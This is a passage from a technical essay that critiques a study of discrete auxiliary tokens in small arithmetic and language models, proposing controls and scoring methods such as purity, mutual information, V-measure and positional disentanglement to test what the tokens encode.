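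Repeats could therefore explain why shuffling does less harm than random replacement. To test this, an experimenter could count the positions where each shuffle changes the token and compare problems with the same count, or use only shuffles that change as many positions as possible.

A shuffle can also overstate the model's dependence on the tokens. If a token normally appears only before the thousands digit, moving it before the units digit creates a combination that never appeared in training, even though the token itself is familiar. Replacing each token with one from the same position in another problem avoids this. Ramji and colleagues also ran reordering tests on their language models, but those concern the order of a longer trace.

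### The missing control with equal positions

None of these tests can show how well the model would have learned to add if it had been trained with constant filler, and Yu and colleagues report no arithmetic model trained that way. If the tokens are inserted between the digits, they occupy the same places as the answer spaces in the multiplication study. Those spaces were part of a format change that raised accuracy by 88 points, so we can't assume that seven extra positions would contribute little to the 22-point gain.

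The fair comparison is a model of the same shape with one fixed filler symbol before every answer digit, trained on the same problems for the same number of updates. It should be trained several times, because scores can vary between runs by as much as 11 points, the gap between the best and worst multiplication models with spaces. If the filler model also reached about 95%, the gain would not require the tokens to carry information, although the original model might still have learned to use them that way. If it stayed near 73%, the extra positions alone would not explain the gain.

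Yu and colleagues trained language models for question answering with a codebook of one symbol, which serves as a partial control. Averaged over their 24 combinations of model and question set, the single symbol improved scores by 2.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and the full codebook improved them by 6.6. More than a third of the improvement therefore didn't require a choice of symbols. But in those experiments the method adds a vector to existing positions, so we can't use this control to measure the effect of extra positions in arithmetic.

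They also tried inserting pause tokens into the language models. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 20 to 29 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning and far below chance, so the models probably often failed to give a usable answer. A filler control can therefore do badly because the model hasn't adapted to the new symbol, which would make the content of the varied tokens look more important than it is. This risk should be smaller for an arithmetic model trained from scratch, since it has no earlier training to disrupt.

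### Letting the answer see only the identities

Even if a filler model performed badly, that wouldn't show which route the original model uses, because the original could have learned to combine a partial message in the token with a calculation in the activations. To rule out the route through the activations, an experimenter can build a model that computes the answer from the token identities alone.

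This check requires two networks. The first reads the problem and writes seven auxiliary tokens. The second receives only those tokens, without the problem or any of the first network's activations, and writes the answer. A single network with an attention mask isn't enough, because information can still pass through the activations at the token positions, as it can in Ramji and colleagues' warm-up.

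If this pair of networks added correctly, the answer would have to depend on the tokens' identities. But the second network never sees the problem, so this design would also require the tokens to encode the complete answer. Training would probably make them stand for digits, and we would learn little about carries.

For each answer digit, a modified version gives the second network the two digits in that column as well as the auxiliary token, but no other part of the problem and none of the earlier answer digits. In the hundreds column of 347 + 256, it would receive 3, 2 and K. The 3 and 2 narrow the answer digit to 5 or 6, and only K can determine which is correct. The token now needs to supply just one bit, but it could still encode the whole digit. To prevent this, the experimenter could limit the codebook to two symbols, which is enough for a carry but not for a digit. If accuracy stayed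 high, the two symbols would have to distinguish columns that receive a carry from those that don't.

Such a model would show that token identities can be enough on their own, but not that the model of Yu and colleagues uses them this way. The experimenter could run the opposite test on that model, keeping the token identities and changing the activations. Two different problems sometimes lead to the same sequence of auxiliary tokens. The experimenter could copy the first layer's activations at the auxiliary positions from one problem into the other, then run the second layer. If the answer stayed the same, it would not depend on anything specific to the problem in those activations. If digits changed to match the other problem, the model would be using the bypass, because the tokens themselves would not have changed.

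## Measuring whether each token stands for one sub-task

Shuffling the auxiliary tokens within each problem lowered the arithmetic model's accuracy from 95.5% to 26.6%, so the tokens' identities matter to the answer. To find out what they stand for, an experimenter can run the model on many problems, record the token before each answer digit, and use a program to identify the sub-task there. A table can then show how often each token occurs with each sub-task.

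### From counts to scores

Let n(t, s) be the number of times token t occurs with sub-task s, n(t) the total for that token, and N the total for all tokens. The simplest score is purity, the share of a token's occurrences that fall under its most frequent sub-task:

purity of t = maxₛ n(t, s) / n(t)

Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a textbook page on sorting documents into groups, defines purity for a whole table in the same way:

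overall purity = (1/N) · Σₜ maxₛ n(t, s)

A token can have high purity simply because one sub-task is very common. Mutual information avoids this problem. It measures, in bits, how much the token reduces our uncertainty about the sub-task:

I(T; S) = H(S) − H(S | T)

Here H(S) = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s) is the entropy of the sub-tasks, or our uncertainty before we see the token, and H(S | T) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, turn this into two scores between 0 and 1:

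homogeneity = 1 − H(S | T) / H(S) = I(T; S) / H(S)

completeness = 1 − H(T | S) / H(T) = I(T; S) / H(T)

Homogeneity is 1 if each token occurs with only one sub-task, and completeness is 1 if each sub-task occurs with only one token. For a one-to-one match, both must be 1. Rosenberg and Hirschberg's V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals 2·I(T; S) / (H(T) + H(S)). Stanford NLP calls this quantity normalised mutual information.

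### When a purity of 90% means nothing

Suppose a carry arrives in only 100 of 1,000 columns. The table shows invented counts for three models.

| Model | Token | No carry arrives | A carry arrives | Token's purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 540 | 60 | 90% |
| A | K | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| B | P | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| B | K | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| C | Nine different tokens, each | 100 | 0 | 100% |
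| C | K | 0 | 100 | 100% |

These counts give the following scores:

| Model | Overall purity | Mutual information (bits) | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Model A's choice of token does not depend on whether a column receives a carry. Both tokens still have a purity of 90%, because 90% of all columns receive no carry. Someone who saw only the purities might conclude that both tokens are used specifically for columns without a carry.

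Model B has the same overall purity, but its tokens are informative. Its K has a purity of only 50%, yet a carry arrives in half of the columns where K appears, five times the usual rate. No carry ever arrives where P appears. Ranking tokens by purity would put model B's K last, below two uninformative tokens.

In model C, you can always tell from the token whether a carry arrives, but the model spreads the columns without a carry over nine tokens. This split doesn't lower purity, as Rosenberg and Hirschberg point out, and purity tends to rise with the number of groups until every item has its own group. Stanford NLP notes that mutual information has the same weakness. A model that uses 23 tokens for ten sub-task labels can therefore reach a higher purity than a model that uses five tokens, even if its tokens don't match the sub-tasks any more closely.

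Purity also depends only on the most frequent sub-task. If a token occurs with one sub-task 52% of the time, the other 48% may all belong to a second sub-task or be spread over nine others. Purity is the same in both cases, but the remaining uncertainty about the sub-task is about 1.0 bit in the first and 2.5 bits in the second. Rosenberg and Hirschberg give an example of two groupings that score the same on a measure that matches each group to a single class, but have V-measures of 0.14 and 0.39.

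### How a one-to-one match can fail

Several tokens may stand for one sub-task, as in model C. This lowers completeness but needn't make the tokens hard to read, since a reader can learn them all as synonyms. It matters more in experiments, where someone who removes one of four synonyms may see little change and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the sub-task's tokens. Synonyms are likely in the arithmetic model because its training penalises immediate repeats.

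One token may also stand for several sub-tasks, which lowers homogeneity. Such a token is called polysemantic, after words with several meanings.

Finally, a token may follow something that isn't on the list of sub-tasks at all. The scores can then be high or low. A token for the answer digit 0, for example, scores well on a test full of carry cascades. To see if the token tells us anything beyond the digit, we can calculate the mutual information among columns with the same answer digit A:

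I(T; S | A) = H(S | A) − H(S | T, A)

If this value is close to zero, the answer digit explains the match. The calculation should treat additions and subtractions separately, because knowing the operation already rules out five of the ten labels.

A meaningful token can also have low purity because its meaning overlaps with more than one label. Suppose a token marks every column that sends a carry to the next. In a random addition, about 50 in every 100 columns well to the left of the units do this. In 45 of them the digits add to 10 or more, and about half of these also receive a carry. In the other five, the digits add to 9 and a carry arrives. The token's purity is 45% if the label UC (a carry arrives) takes precedence over SC (the column generates a carry), and 90% if SC takes precedence. Because the order of precedence alone can change the score this much, anyone who reports purity for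 overlapping labels has to state it.

### The profiles of the arithmetic tokens

Before asking what the tokens mean, it is worth checking for codebook collapse. *Lngram v2* (2026), a paper on a language-model memory that uses discrete codes as addresses, does this with the effective number of codes:

N_eff = exp(H), with the entropy H in natural units

N_eff is the number of equally common codes that would be as varied as the codes actually used. Each set of codes in the paper has an average N_eff of about eight. The most common code accounts for about 30% of uses, and every code is used.

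Yu and colleagues found 23 of their 30 arithmetic tokens in use on the 2,600 test problems. With seven tokens per problem, there are 18,200 occurrences. The paper gives counts for eight tokens, which cover 13,131 of these. Even if the remaining occurrences were spread evenly over the other 15 tokens, N_eff would be only about 13. The codebook hasn't collapsed, but its use is much less varied than it would be if all 23 tokens were equally common.

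The table shows the profiles of those eight tokens. US and UD are cascades of carries and borrows, UB is a column where a borrow arrives, and MD is a subtraction column without a borrow. The table's last column gives figures from elsewhere in the same paper.

| Token | Uses | Most frequent sub-task | Purity | Reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t21 | 719 | US | 93% | US, 94% |
| t23 | 687 | UD | 88% | UD, 88% |
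| t14 | 1,242 | UD | 73% | UD, 74% |
| t7 | 1,026 | UB and UD combined | 90% | – |
| t6 | 1,438 | US | 52% | UC, 27% |
| t20 | 283 | UB | 24% | UD, 84% |
| t1 | 6,359 | MD | 24% | UC, 30% |
| t5 | 1,377 | UB | 21% | MD, 65% |

The purities of t21 and t23 are well above the base rates. Both tokens appear mainly at the thousands digit. About half of the thousands columns in the test's additions are probably US, and the counts for t23 imply a similar share of UD in subtractions. A token that only distinguished additions from subtractions at that digit could have a purity of about 50%. But about 99% of t21's uses in additions are US, and about 95% of t23's uses in subtractions are UD. So both tokens carry more information than the operation alone, although the answer digit may explain the additional information.

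The entry for t7 pools two sub-tasks, so it isn't a purity in the usual sense. Its purity for a single label could be anywhere from 45% to 90%.

Yu and colleagues display the complete table as a heatmap, where each cell shows the share of a token's uses that fall under one sub-task. This makes specialised tokens easy to spot, but it doesn't show how common each sub-task is or how often the model uses each token. If UD made up half of all columns, even a model that chose tokens at random would produce a bright stripe under UD. We also can't calculate homogeneity or completeness from the heatmap without those totals, so a table of raw counts would have been more useful.

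### Is the purity at least 70% for most tokens?

According to Yu and colleagues, for most of the 23 tokens (that is, at least 12), the most frequent sub-task accounts for at least 70% of the token's occurrences. Their text and tables give this percentage, the token's purity, for 14 tokens. Even if we take the highest figure given for each, seven fall below 70% (t0, t1, t3, t5, t6, t8 and t10), six reach it, and t7 is unclear. The claim can still be true, but only if at least five of the remaining nine tokens reach 70%.

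Even then, it would describe most of the tokens but not most of their uses. The most common token, t1, has one of the lowest purities. We can work out an upper limit for overall purity by assuming that all 15 tokens without a published count have a purity of 100%:

(5,735 + 5,069) / 18,200 ≈ 59%

Of the occurrences of the eight tokens in the table, 5,735 fall under their token's most frequent sub-task. Using the highest figure reported anywhere for each token raises the limit to 66%, so a reader who assigned each token its most frequent sub-task would be wrong at least about a third of the time.

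The conflicting figures are a bigger problem than the low ones. The heatmap caption lists t20 among the purest tokens, with 84% UD, but a later table gives it as an example of a polysemantic token, with 24% UB. Different orders of precedence among the labels can't explain this. Every UD column also fits UB and ME (equal digits), but a fixed order would give all such columns the same label, so at least 84% of t20's uses would share a label. For the same reason, precedence can't explain t6's two figures. It could explain the smaller difference for t1, and perhaps the one for t5.

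The tables may come from different training runs or different subsets of the problems. Token numbers are arbitrary, so t20 in one run has no connection with t20 in another. Without the code or the raw counts, we can't tell which figure is right.

The published profiles also cover only half of the labels, since none of the 14 tokens has SA, SC, SS, MB or ME as its most frequent sub-task. Yu and colleagues match the state "a carry is certain" to tokens that concentrate on SC and MB, and "no carry" to tokens that concentrate on SA and MD, but they don't name these tokens or give their purities. They therefore give figures for only one of the three states when they claim that the codebook recovers the three-way carry state.

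### Why one token may go with several sub-tasks

A polysemantic token like t1 may be a fallback that the model emits when the choice of token makes little difference. It would then appear in many kinds of columns, and replacing it with another common token would often leave the answer unchanged.

A token's meaning may also depend on its position. Suppose a token occurs 100 times in the tens column, always with SC, and 100 times in the hundreds column, always with MB. Its purity is 50%, but the model can still distinguish the two sub-tasks perfectly because it has access to the position.

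The list of sub-tasks may also be wrong. Some models in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* compute a redundant yes-or-no carry, and a token for it would appear under both the SC and UC labels. The published token t6 may also represent a sub-task missing from the list. The digits add to 9 in 78% of its uses, but only 52% are labelled US, which leaves 26% where the digits add to 9 under another label. Most of these must be additions, since 79% of t6's uses are, or else nearly all the subtraction uses would have digits that happen to add to 9. So t6 could mean "the digits add to 9", which is the uncertain state. If so, its meaning is much narrower than a purity of 52% suggests. To test this, we would check whether t6 also appears when the digits add to 9 and no carry arrives. If it appears only when a carry arrives, the answer digit 0 explains its use equally well.

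The model may also have too few tokens. The codebook has 30 symbols, but ten labels at seven answer positions give up to 70 combinations (slightly fewer in practice, since nothing can arrive from the right of the units column). This is a shortage only if the model uses different tokens for the same sub-task at different positions. Otherwise, ten tokens would be enough.

An experimenter can separate these explanations with four tests.

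| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Compare the token's sub-tasks with the base rates, and replace it with other common tokens | The shares are close to the base rates, and the answer rarely changes |
| Meaning depends on position | Count again, separately for each operation and answer position | Purity rises by more than it does with shuffled labels |
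| Wrong list | Count again with other labels, such as the answer digit, the three-way state or the sum of the column's digits | One of these fits the token much better |
| Too few tokens | Train new models with larger codebooks | Tokens with several uses give way to tokens with one |

The tests on existing counts should come first because they need no further training. More than one explanation can be right. For example, a model with too few tokens might reuse one at different positions, and the tests for both explanations would then give a positive result.

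Splitting the counts or enlarging the codebook tends to raise purity even for a token with no meaning, so the experimenter needs to compare purity with chance in both cases. A larger codebook shouldn't count as an improvement if it only adds synonyms, which lower completeness.

### Was it spare capacity?

Yu and colleagues suggest that some tokens are polysemantic because the codebook has spare capacity at the leading digit, where they say the carry state varies most. This seems backwards, because a model with spare symbols could give each role its own token. They compare the effect to polysemantic neurons in ordinary networks, but the usual explanation for those is that a network may have to represent more features than it has neurons.

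The position doesn't fit either. The leading digit occurs once per problem, or 2,600 times in the whole test, so at least 3,759 of t1's 6,359 uses are at other positions. In an addition, working out the leading digit may also require every column, but the result is a single bit, 0 or 1.

A simple shortage of tokens seems unlikely, since seven tokens never appear in the test. On question answering, doubling the codebook from 32 to 64 tokens changed accuracy by at most half a point, so those models don't seem to have been short of tokens. Yu and colleagues report no such comparison for arithmetic.

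A more likely cause for t1, at least in part, is the power law in the training objective, which favours a few very common tokens. A token that is more common than any sub-task can't be pure. If a sub-task makes up a share b of all columns and a token makes up a share f, the sub-task can account for at most b/f of the token's uses. The token t1 fills 35% of positions. If the ten labels were equally common in the test, its purity could be at most

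10% / 35% ≈ 29%

The reported purity is 24%, or 30% in the other table. So the low purity may largely follow from how common the token is, though that wouldn't explain t5 and t20, which are much rarer. An experimenter could check this by training the model with a target that makes all tokens equally common and seeing whether a token like t1 still appears.

### Descriptions written by a language model

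Yu and colleagues also asked Claude Haiku, a small commercial language model, to describe each token's role in one sentence. For each token, they collected the ten test examples in which the arithmetic model gave it the highest probability. The table summarises the published descriptions.

| Token | Most frequent sub-task | What the description names |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | UC, 47% | The tens digit in additions, whatever the carry |
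| t1 | UC, 30% | The fourth digit in additions when a carry arrives |
| t2 | UC, 70% | A ones digit of 0 when the ones digits add to 10 or more |
| t3 | UC, 44% | The hundreds digit in additions, with carries from the tens |
| t5 | MD, 65% | A ones digit of 0, across several sub-tasks and operations |
| t6 | UC, 27% | A ones digit of 0, whatever the operation or carry |
| t8 | MD, 26% | The tens digit in both operations, with various carries |
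| t10 | UB, 41% | Borrows that pass through the middle and later digits |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the descriptions match the sub-task labels, but only those for t1, t3 and t10 clearly name something like the token's most frequent sub-task. The descriptions of t0 and t8 name a position, and those of t5 and t6 name a result of 0. The descriptions of t0 and t6 also state that the carry makes no difference. The description of t2 fits generating a carry better than receiving one. If the descriptions are accurate, they support the view that many tokens follow positions and digits.

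But there are good reasons to be cautious about them. The ten examples for t1 are less than 0.2% of its uses, and the selection favours the clearest cases. They may also all come from the same group of test problems, in which case anything those problems have in common will look like the token's meaning. And t1 is described as belonging to the fourth digit, but that digit can account for at most 2,600 of its 6,359 uses (41%).

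The description of t3 doesn't fit the paper's example, 959,271 + 040,756. There, t3 marks the units column, where 1 + 6 = 7 involves no carry, but the description links it to the hundreds digit and to carries from the tens. Two descriptions also call d2 the tens and d3 the hundreds, but the model writes its seven digits in the order d0 to d6, so d2 is the ten thousands and d3 the thousands. The names would still be wrong if the digits were numbered from the right, because d2 would then be the hundreds.

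Yu and colleagues write that specialised tokens get crisp descriptions and polysemantic tokens get vaguer ones, but the description of t1, their main example of a polysemantic token, is among the most specific. The model's confidence in a token doesn't measure specialisation either. The table lists the eight tokens with the highest average confidence, and neither t21 nor t23 is among them.

Descriptions are easy to test in arithmetic. The experimenter turns a description into a rule that a program can apply, then counts how often the rule holds when the token appears and how often the token appears when the rule holds. Both counts must use examples that the language model didn't see. For t6, we could compare the rules "the answer digit is 0", "the digits add to 9" and "the column is US" in this way. If the best rule also did well on new problems, it would be a better description than any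 of the ten labels chosen in advance.

### Minimum checks

Every purity needs a base rate for comparison, which is the share of the same sub-task among all columns with the same operation and answer position, whichever token appears there. Yu and colleagues give a similar baseline for ScienceQA, where a random choice of tokens would give a topic purity of 0.17 because some topics are more common than others. They give no baseline for arithmetic, where the base rates are harder to guess because the test set deliberately contains many cascades.

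The test problems should be absent from the training data, and the experimenter should use one half of them to find each token's most frequent sub-task and the other half to measure that sub-task's share of the token's uses. Using the same problems for both steps overestimates the share on average, because a sub-task may rank first partly by chance. The bias is negligible for a token with thousands of uses but large for rare ones. If six topics are equally common and a meaningless token occurs 30 times, its most frequent topic will account for about 26% of those occurrences on average, compared with a true share of 17%. In Yu and colleagues' ScienceQA analysis, longer runs of tokens are purer, but some of the runs occur little more than 30 times. Longer runs are usually rarer, so chance may account for some of this trend.

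Shuffling the labels shows how large such effects are. The experimenter gives each problem the sub-task labels of another problem with the same operation, recalculates the scores, and repeats this about a thousand times. A real match should score higher than nearly all the shuffled versions. Moving a whole problem's labels together is better than shuffling single columns, because the columns in a cascade aren't independent. Four US columns in one sum are closer to one observation than to four. Moving the labels together also keeps each one at its own answer position, so a token can't score higher than the shuffled versions merely by marking the position.

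Counting the tokens that an untrained model emits is a useful extra control. Darade and Thorat recovered much of an intermediate result from untrained networks, so tokens chosen from such activations might also match some sub-tasks.

Finally, the experimenter needs several models trained from different random starting points. All the published profiles appear to describe a single arithmetic model, and the arithmetic tables have no error bars. The error bars for question answering reflect the choice of test questions but not the randomness of training. With one model, we can't tell whether a token like t21 appears in every training run or just happened to appear in this one.

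Token numbers are arbitrary, so we can't compare t21 in one model with t21 in another, but we can compare the models' homogeneity and completeness scores, which don't depend on the numbering. We can also count how often each token of one model occurs with each token of another on the same problems, and calculate the same scores from that table. If the two models' tokens match each other much better than they match the sub-task labels, the models probably share a way of dividing the task that isn't in the list of sub-tasks.

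## Testing position and order

Yu and colleagues claim that their arithmetic tokens specialise by position as well as by sub-task, with each token "locked to one or two answer positions". Position can matter in three ways. A token may appear only before certain digits. Its meaning may depend on where it appears, so that K marks a carry before the thousands digit and a borrow before the tens digit. The answer may also depend on the order of the tokens, so that K P and P K lead to different digits. None of these implies the others. For example, K could appear before any digit and always mark a carry, but moving it to another column would still change the sum.

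### Measuring position in an invented language

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, trained pairs of neural networks to communicate using symbols with no preassigned meaning. The sender is given an object with several attributes, such as a colour and a shape, and produces a fixed-length message. The receiver is given only the message and has to identify every attribute.

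Their measure of positional disentanglement, posdis, is high if each place in the message gives information about only one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) · Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

L is the length of the message, sⱼ is the symbol in place j, and H is entropy. For each place, a₁ is the attribute that the symbol tells us most about, and a₂ is the runner-up. The order-free counterpart, bosdis (for "bag of symbols"), uses the number of times each symbol occurs:

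bosdis = (1/V) · Σₖ [I(nₖ; a₁) − I(nₖ; a₂)] / H(nₖ)

V is the number of symbols and nₖ is how often symbol k occurs in the message. Both measures have a maximum of 1. The table shows three made-up languages for the same four objects.

| Object | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | K K | K T | K P |
| Red square | K P | R K | T R |
| Blue circle | P K | T P | R T |
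| Blue square | P P | P R | P K |
| posdis | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bosdis | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Messages still correct with the two symbols reversed | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In language A, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The first symbol has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it about colour, so its term is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. In language B, each colour and shape has its own symbol, which can appear in either place. The first symbol has an entropy of 2 bits, 1 about colour and 1 about shape, so its term is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. In language C, no symbol stands for a colour or a shape. K in first place means a red circle, and K in second place means a blue square.

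To apply posdis to addition, we can treat the carry into each column as an attribute and test which carry the token before each digit gives information about. Chaabouni and colleagues used every combination of attribute values, so their attributes were independent. Neighbouring carries in random sums are almost independent too, with less than 0.01 bits of mutual information. But the carries in a long cascade are all the same, so if the test set were full of cascades, a token that tracked exactly one carry would seem to track several and get a low score.

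The receiver may need a position even if its score is low. Chaabouni and colleagues examined a language with three-symbol messages and a posdis of 0.70. The second and third symbols each mostly gave one attribute, while the first gave a little information about both and was nearly useless on its own. But when they replaced the first symbol with the first symbol of another message, the receiver named both attributes correctly only 61% of the time, because it had relied on that symbol whenever one of the others was ambiguous. A polysemantic token such as t1 might also help resolve ambiguity in other tokens.

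### A message can be informative and unused

In that game, the receiver can't succeed without the message. An arithmetic model also has the problem in its input, so its extra tokens may hold information that it never uses. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "positive signaling", where a message depends on what the sender observes or does, from "positive listening", where a message changes the receiver's behaviour.

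Two networks were trained to play a simple game with new payoffs in every round. Before choosing an action, each player could send the other a message. The messages predicted the sender's next action, but changing the message had almost no effect on the other player in 89% of rounds in the smallest version of the game and 99.9% in the largest.

When Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the sender's original messages were still just as closely related to its actions. They were related because the network computed the action and the message from the same activations. The relationship persisted even when the part of the network that produced the messages was untrained, and it largely disappeared when a separate network produced them.

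An auxiliary token could become correlated with carries in the same way. The shuffle test rules this out for the sequence as a whole, but not for individual tokens. Lowe and colleagues define positive listening as requiring only that some message changes the receiver's behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this requirement relatively weak. A model that responded to t21 and ignored the other 22 tokens in use would meet it.

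Averages can also hide a token's effect. Lowe and colleagues describe a player who always responds correctly to the other's message, but whose best response depends on that round's payoffs. Over many rounds, each message precedes each action equally often, so the message seems to have no effect. Similarly, a carry token changes a 5 to a 6 in one sum and a 2 to a 3 in another, so across all sums it may not correlate with any particular digit. The test therefore has to change only the token within a single problem and compare the results.

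### Are the arithmetic tokens locked to positions?

Yu and colleagues state the claim in two ways. The main text has each token locked to one or two answer positions, while an appendix has it appear "predominantly" at one or two. They report the number of positions for six tokens:

| Token | Uses | Different positions |
|---|---|---|
| t21 | 719 | 1 |
| t23 | 687 | 3 |
| t14 | 1,242 | 3 |
| t20 | 283 | 3 |
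| t5 | 1,377 | 4 |
| t1 | 6,359 | 5 |

Only t21 fits the strict version. The worked sum 959,271 + 040,756 is another counterexample. According to the main text, the model writes t2 at every position in the cascade except one, where it writes t6, so t2 appears at more than two positions in a single answer.

The weaker version could still hold for t14 and t23, because a single stray use is enough to add a position to the count. It can't hold fully for t1. No token can appear more than 2,600 times at one position, the number of test problems, so t1's two most common positions account for at most 5,200 of its uses, or 82%. (The paper describes t1's five positions as all of them, but the answer has seven digits. The published counts for eight tokens also add up to 13,131, slightly more than five positions could hold.)

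A better measure would be the share of a token's uses that fall at its two most common positions. For a token with no preference, the share would be about 2/7, or 29%.

Complete locking would also be a poor use of the codebook. If every token appeared at only one position, each would use log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits to encode that position, even though the model already knows which digit comes next. From the published counts, the entropy of the tokens is at most about 3.7 bits, so less than 0.9 bits per token would be left for everything else.

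### Position 3 or a cascade at position 3?

A token that only marks a position can look like a cascade token if cascades are common at that position. Suppose that in 1,000 additions, cascades pass through the thousands column 500 times and the other columns 500 times in total, so about 14% of all answer positions are in a cascade. Token X appears before every thousands digit, Y appears before the thousands digit only during a cascade, and Z appears wherever there is a cascade.

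| Token | Share of its uses in a cascade | How often it appears: thousands, cascade | Thousands, no cascade | Other columns, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Y | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Z | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Half of X's uses are in a cascade, more than three times the overall rate, although X tells us nothing about cascades beyond its position. To remove this effect, we can calculate the mutual information with the position P held fixed, as we did earlier with the answer digit:

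I(T; S | P) = H(S | P) − H(S | T, P)

Tokens like X contribute nothing to this quantity. The quantity can't distinguish Y from Z, so we also need to check whether the token appears in cascades at other positions.

The token t21 appears only before the thousands digit, but in just 719 of 2,600 problems, so it is clearly not like X. It resembles Y, though as noted earlier, it is unclear whether it marks the cascade or the answer digit 0. The token t0 may be like X, since according to its published description it marks the tens digit in additions, whatever the carry.

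For a token that appears at several positions, such as t14, the same counts can show whether its meaning changes with position. Researchers disagree about how to classify tokens whose meaning does change. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) describes earlier work that counted a language as non-compositional if a symbol's meaning depended on its context. Language A is non-compositional by that standard, because its K means red in first position and circle in second, yet its posdis is perfect.

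### What the first token could usefully hold

In addition, the model writes the highest digit first, which creates an ordering problem that the invented languages don't have. In a six-digit sum, that digit is SV₅, the carry out of the highest column (counting from 0 at the units), and it can depend on the units column. The first auxiliary token comes before that digit.

The problem rarely arises in random sums. The top column determines the leading digit 90% of the time, and the top three columns 99.9%. A model trained mostly on such sums could produce its first token without using the lower columns.

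In a long cascade, the first token could simply name the leading digit, but then the model would have to do all the work one step early. It can't list all six carries either, because they have 64 combinations and the codebook has only 30 symbols. A more useful message would be a partial result, such as SV₂, the carry out of the lower three columns. The next step would then only have to combine it with the upper three:

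SV₅ = TriAdd(TriAdd(TriAdd(ST₅, ST₄), ST₃), SV₂)

In 959,271 + 040,756, the token would record that SV₂ is 1. The model would then compute that the upper three columns each add to 9 and pass this carry on, so the leading digit is 1. Heads in the one-layer addition model described earlier typically cover three columns, so one such token could double the number of columns across which a similar model can track a carry.

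This token would look meaningless in the published analysis, which compares each token with the sub-task in the column of the next digit. In random sums, SV₂ and SV₅ are almost independent, so a perfectly reliable token for SV₂ would appear about equally often before a leading 0 and a leading 1. This may be one reason Yu and colleagues find more polysemantic tokens at the leading digit. To find tokens that carry a sub-task from another column, we would have to compare the token at each position with the carry out of every column.

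Two sums can test whether the first token holds anything about the lower columns that the leading digit doesn't already show:

- 500,271 + 600,756 = 1,101,027, where SV₂ is 1
- 500,221 + 600,756 = 1,100,977, where SV₂ is 0

The top column produces the leading 1 in both. The first token should therefore stay the same if it encodes the leading digit, but change if it holds SV₂. The first token could differ within a single pair for some other reason, so the test needs many such pairs.

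Once the model has written the leading digit, the rest of a cascade is easier. Each written digit reveals whether a carry arrived in its column:

SVₙ = (Aₙ₊₁ − SAₙ₊₁) mod 10

If column n adds to 9, the carry it sends on is the same as the carry it receives, so SVₙ₋₁ = SVₙ. In the worked sum, the leading 1 implies that a carry arrives in the next column, which must give 0. That 0 implies that a carry arrives in the column after it, and so on to the end of the cascade. The model therefore only has to look ahead once, at the leading digit. It doesn't need the repeated t2's to pass the carry along, although it may never have learned this shortcut and may use them anyway.

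### How reversing the answer changes the prediction

If the model writes the units digit first, it never has to look ahead, because it can infer each carry from the column it has just added and the digit it wrote there, as in Lee and colleagues' reversed sums.

| | Highest digit first | Lowest digit first |
|---|---|---|
| First token | May need information from all six columns | No carry to report |
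| Last token | No carry to report | The carry that becomes the leading digit |
| Tokens that may change if only the tens column changes | First to sixth | Second to seventh |
| Benefit expected from carry tokens | Greatest in long cascades | Small, whatever the length of the cascade |

Reversal might also weaken position-locking. When the highest digit comes first, the first token serves a different purpose from the last. With reversed answers, the model can repeat the same step in almost every column, so using different tokens at different positions would help less.

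Training a small model on reversed answers, with and without auxiliary tokens, would test these predictions. Lee and colleagues reached full accuracy with reversed answers and no written carries, so the model without tokens would probably have little room to improve. If it fell short and adding the tokens brought it to full accuracy, looking ahead for carries couldn't explain the gain. The extra positions would be another possible explanation.

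### Reordering and cutting abstract traces

Ramji and colleagues tested whether the order of auxiliary tokens matters in language models. For each problem, they let the model write its auxiliary tokens, shuffled them, and then let it write its response. In a separate test, they kept the order but stopped the auxiliary tokens after 32. For comparison, they did the same to models that reason in words, shuffling whole steps instead of single tokens. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B.

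| Model | Intact | Reordered | Cut to 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary tokens, warm-up only | 87.4% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Auxiliary tokens, with reinforcement learning | 90.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Reasoning in words, with reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| Original model, no further training | 82.4% | – | – |

(The scores for intact auxiliary tokens are up to 0.6 points lower than those in the paper's main results.)

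Reordering lowers the model's accuracy by 7.8 points after reinforcement learning, compared with 4.2 before. On MATH-500 alone, the difference between the two drops is only 18 problems, but the same pattern appears on two other benchmarks. This pattern fits Ramji and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning teaches the model useful sequences. However, the drop may also grow because reinforcement learning makes the model's traces more alike, so a shuffled trace differs more from what the model usually produces.

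With reordered tokens, the final model solved only two more of the 500 problems than the original model. The original model is a poor baseline for judging how much of the improvement depends on order, because it gets its 82.4% by reasoning in words and so doesn't show what the trained model can do without a message in its tokens. A model trained on answers alone scored 85.8%, 3 points better than the model with reordered tokens. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, reordering lowered the score to 49.2, below the original model's 51.1. Badly ordered tokens may therefore mislead the model.

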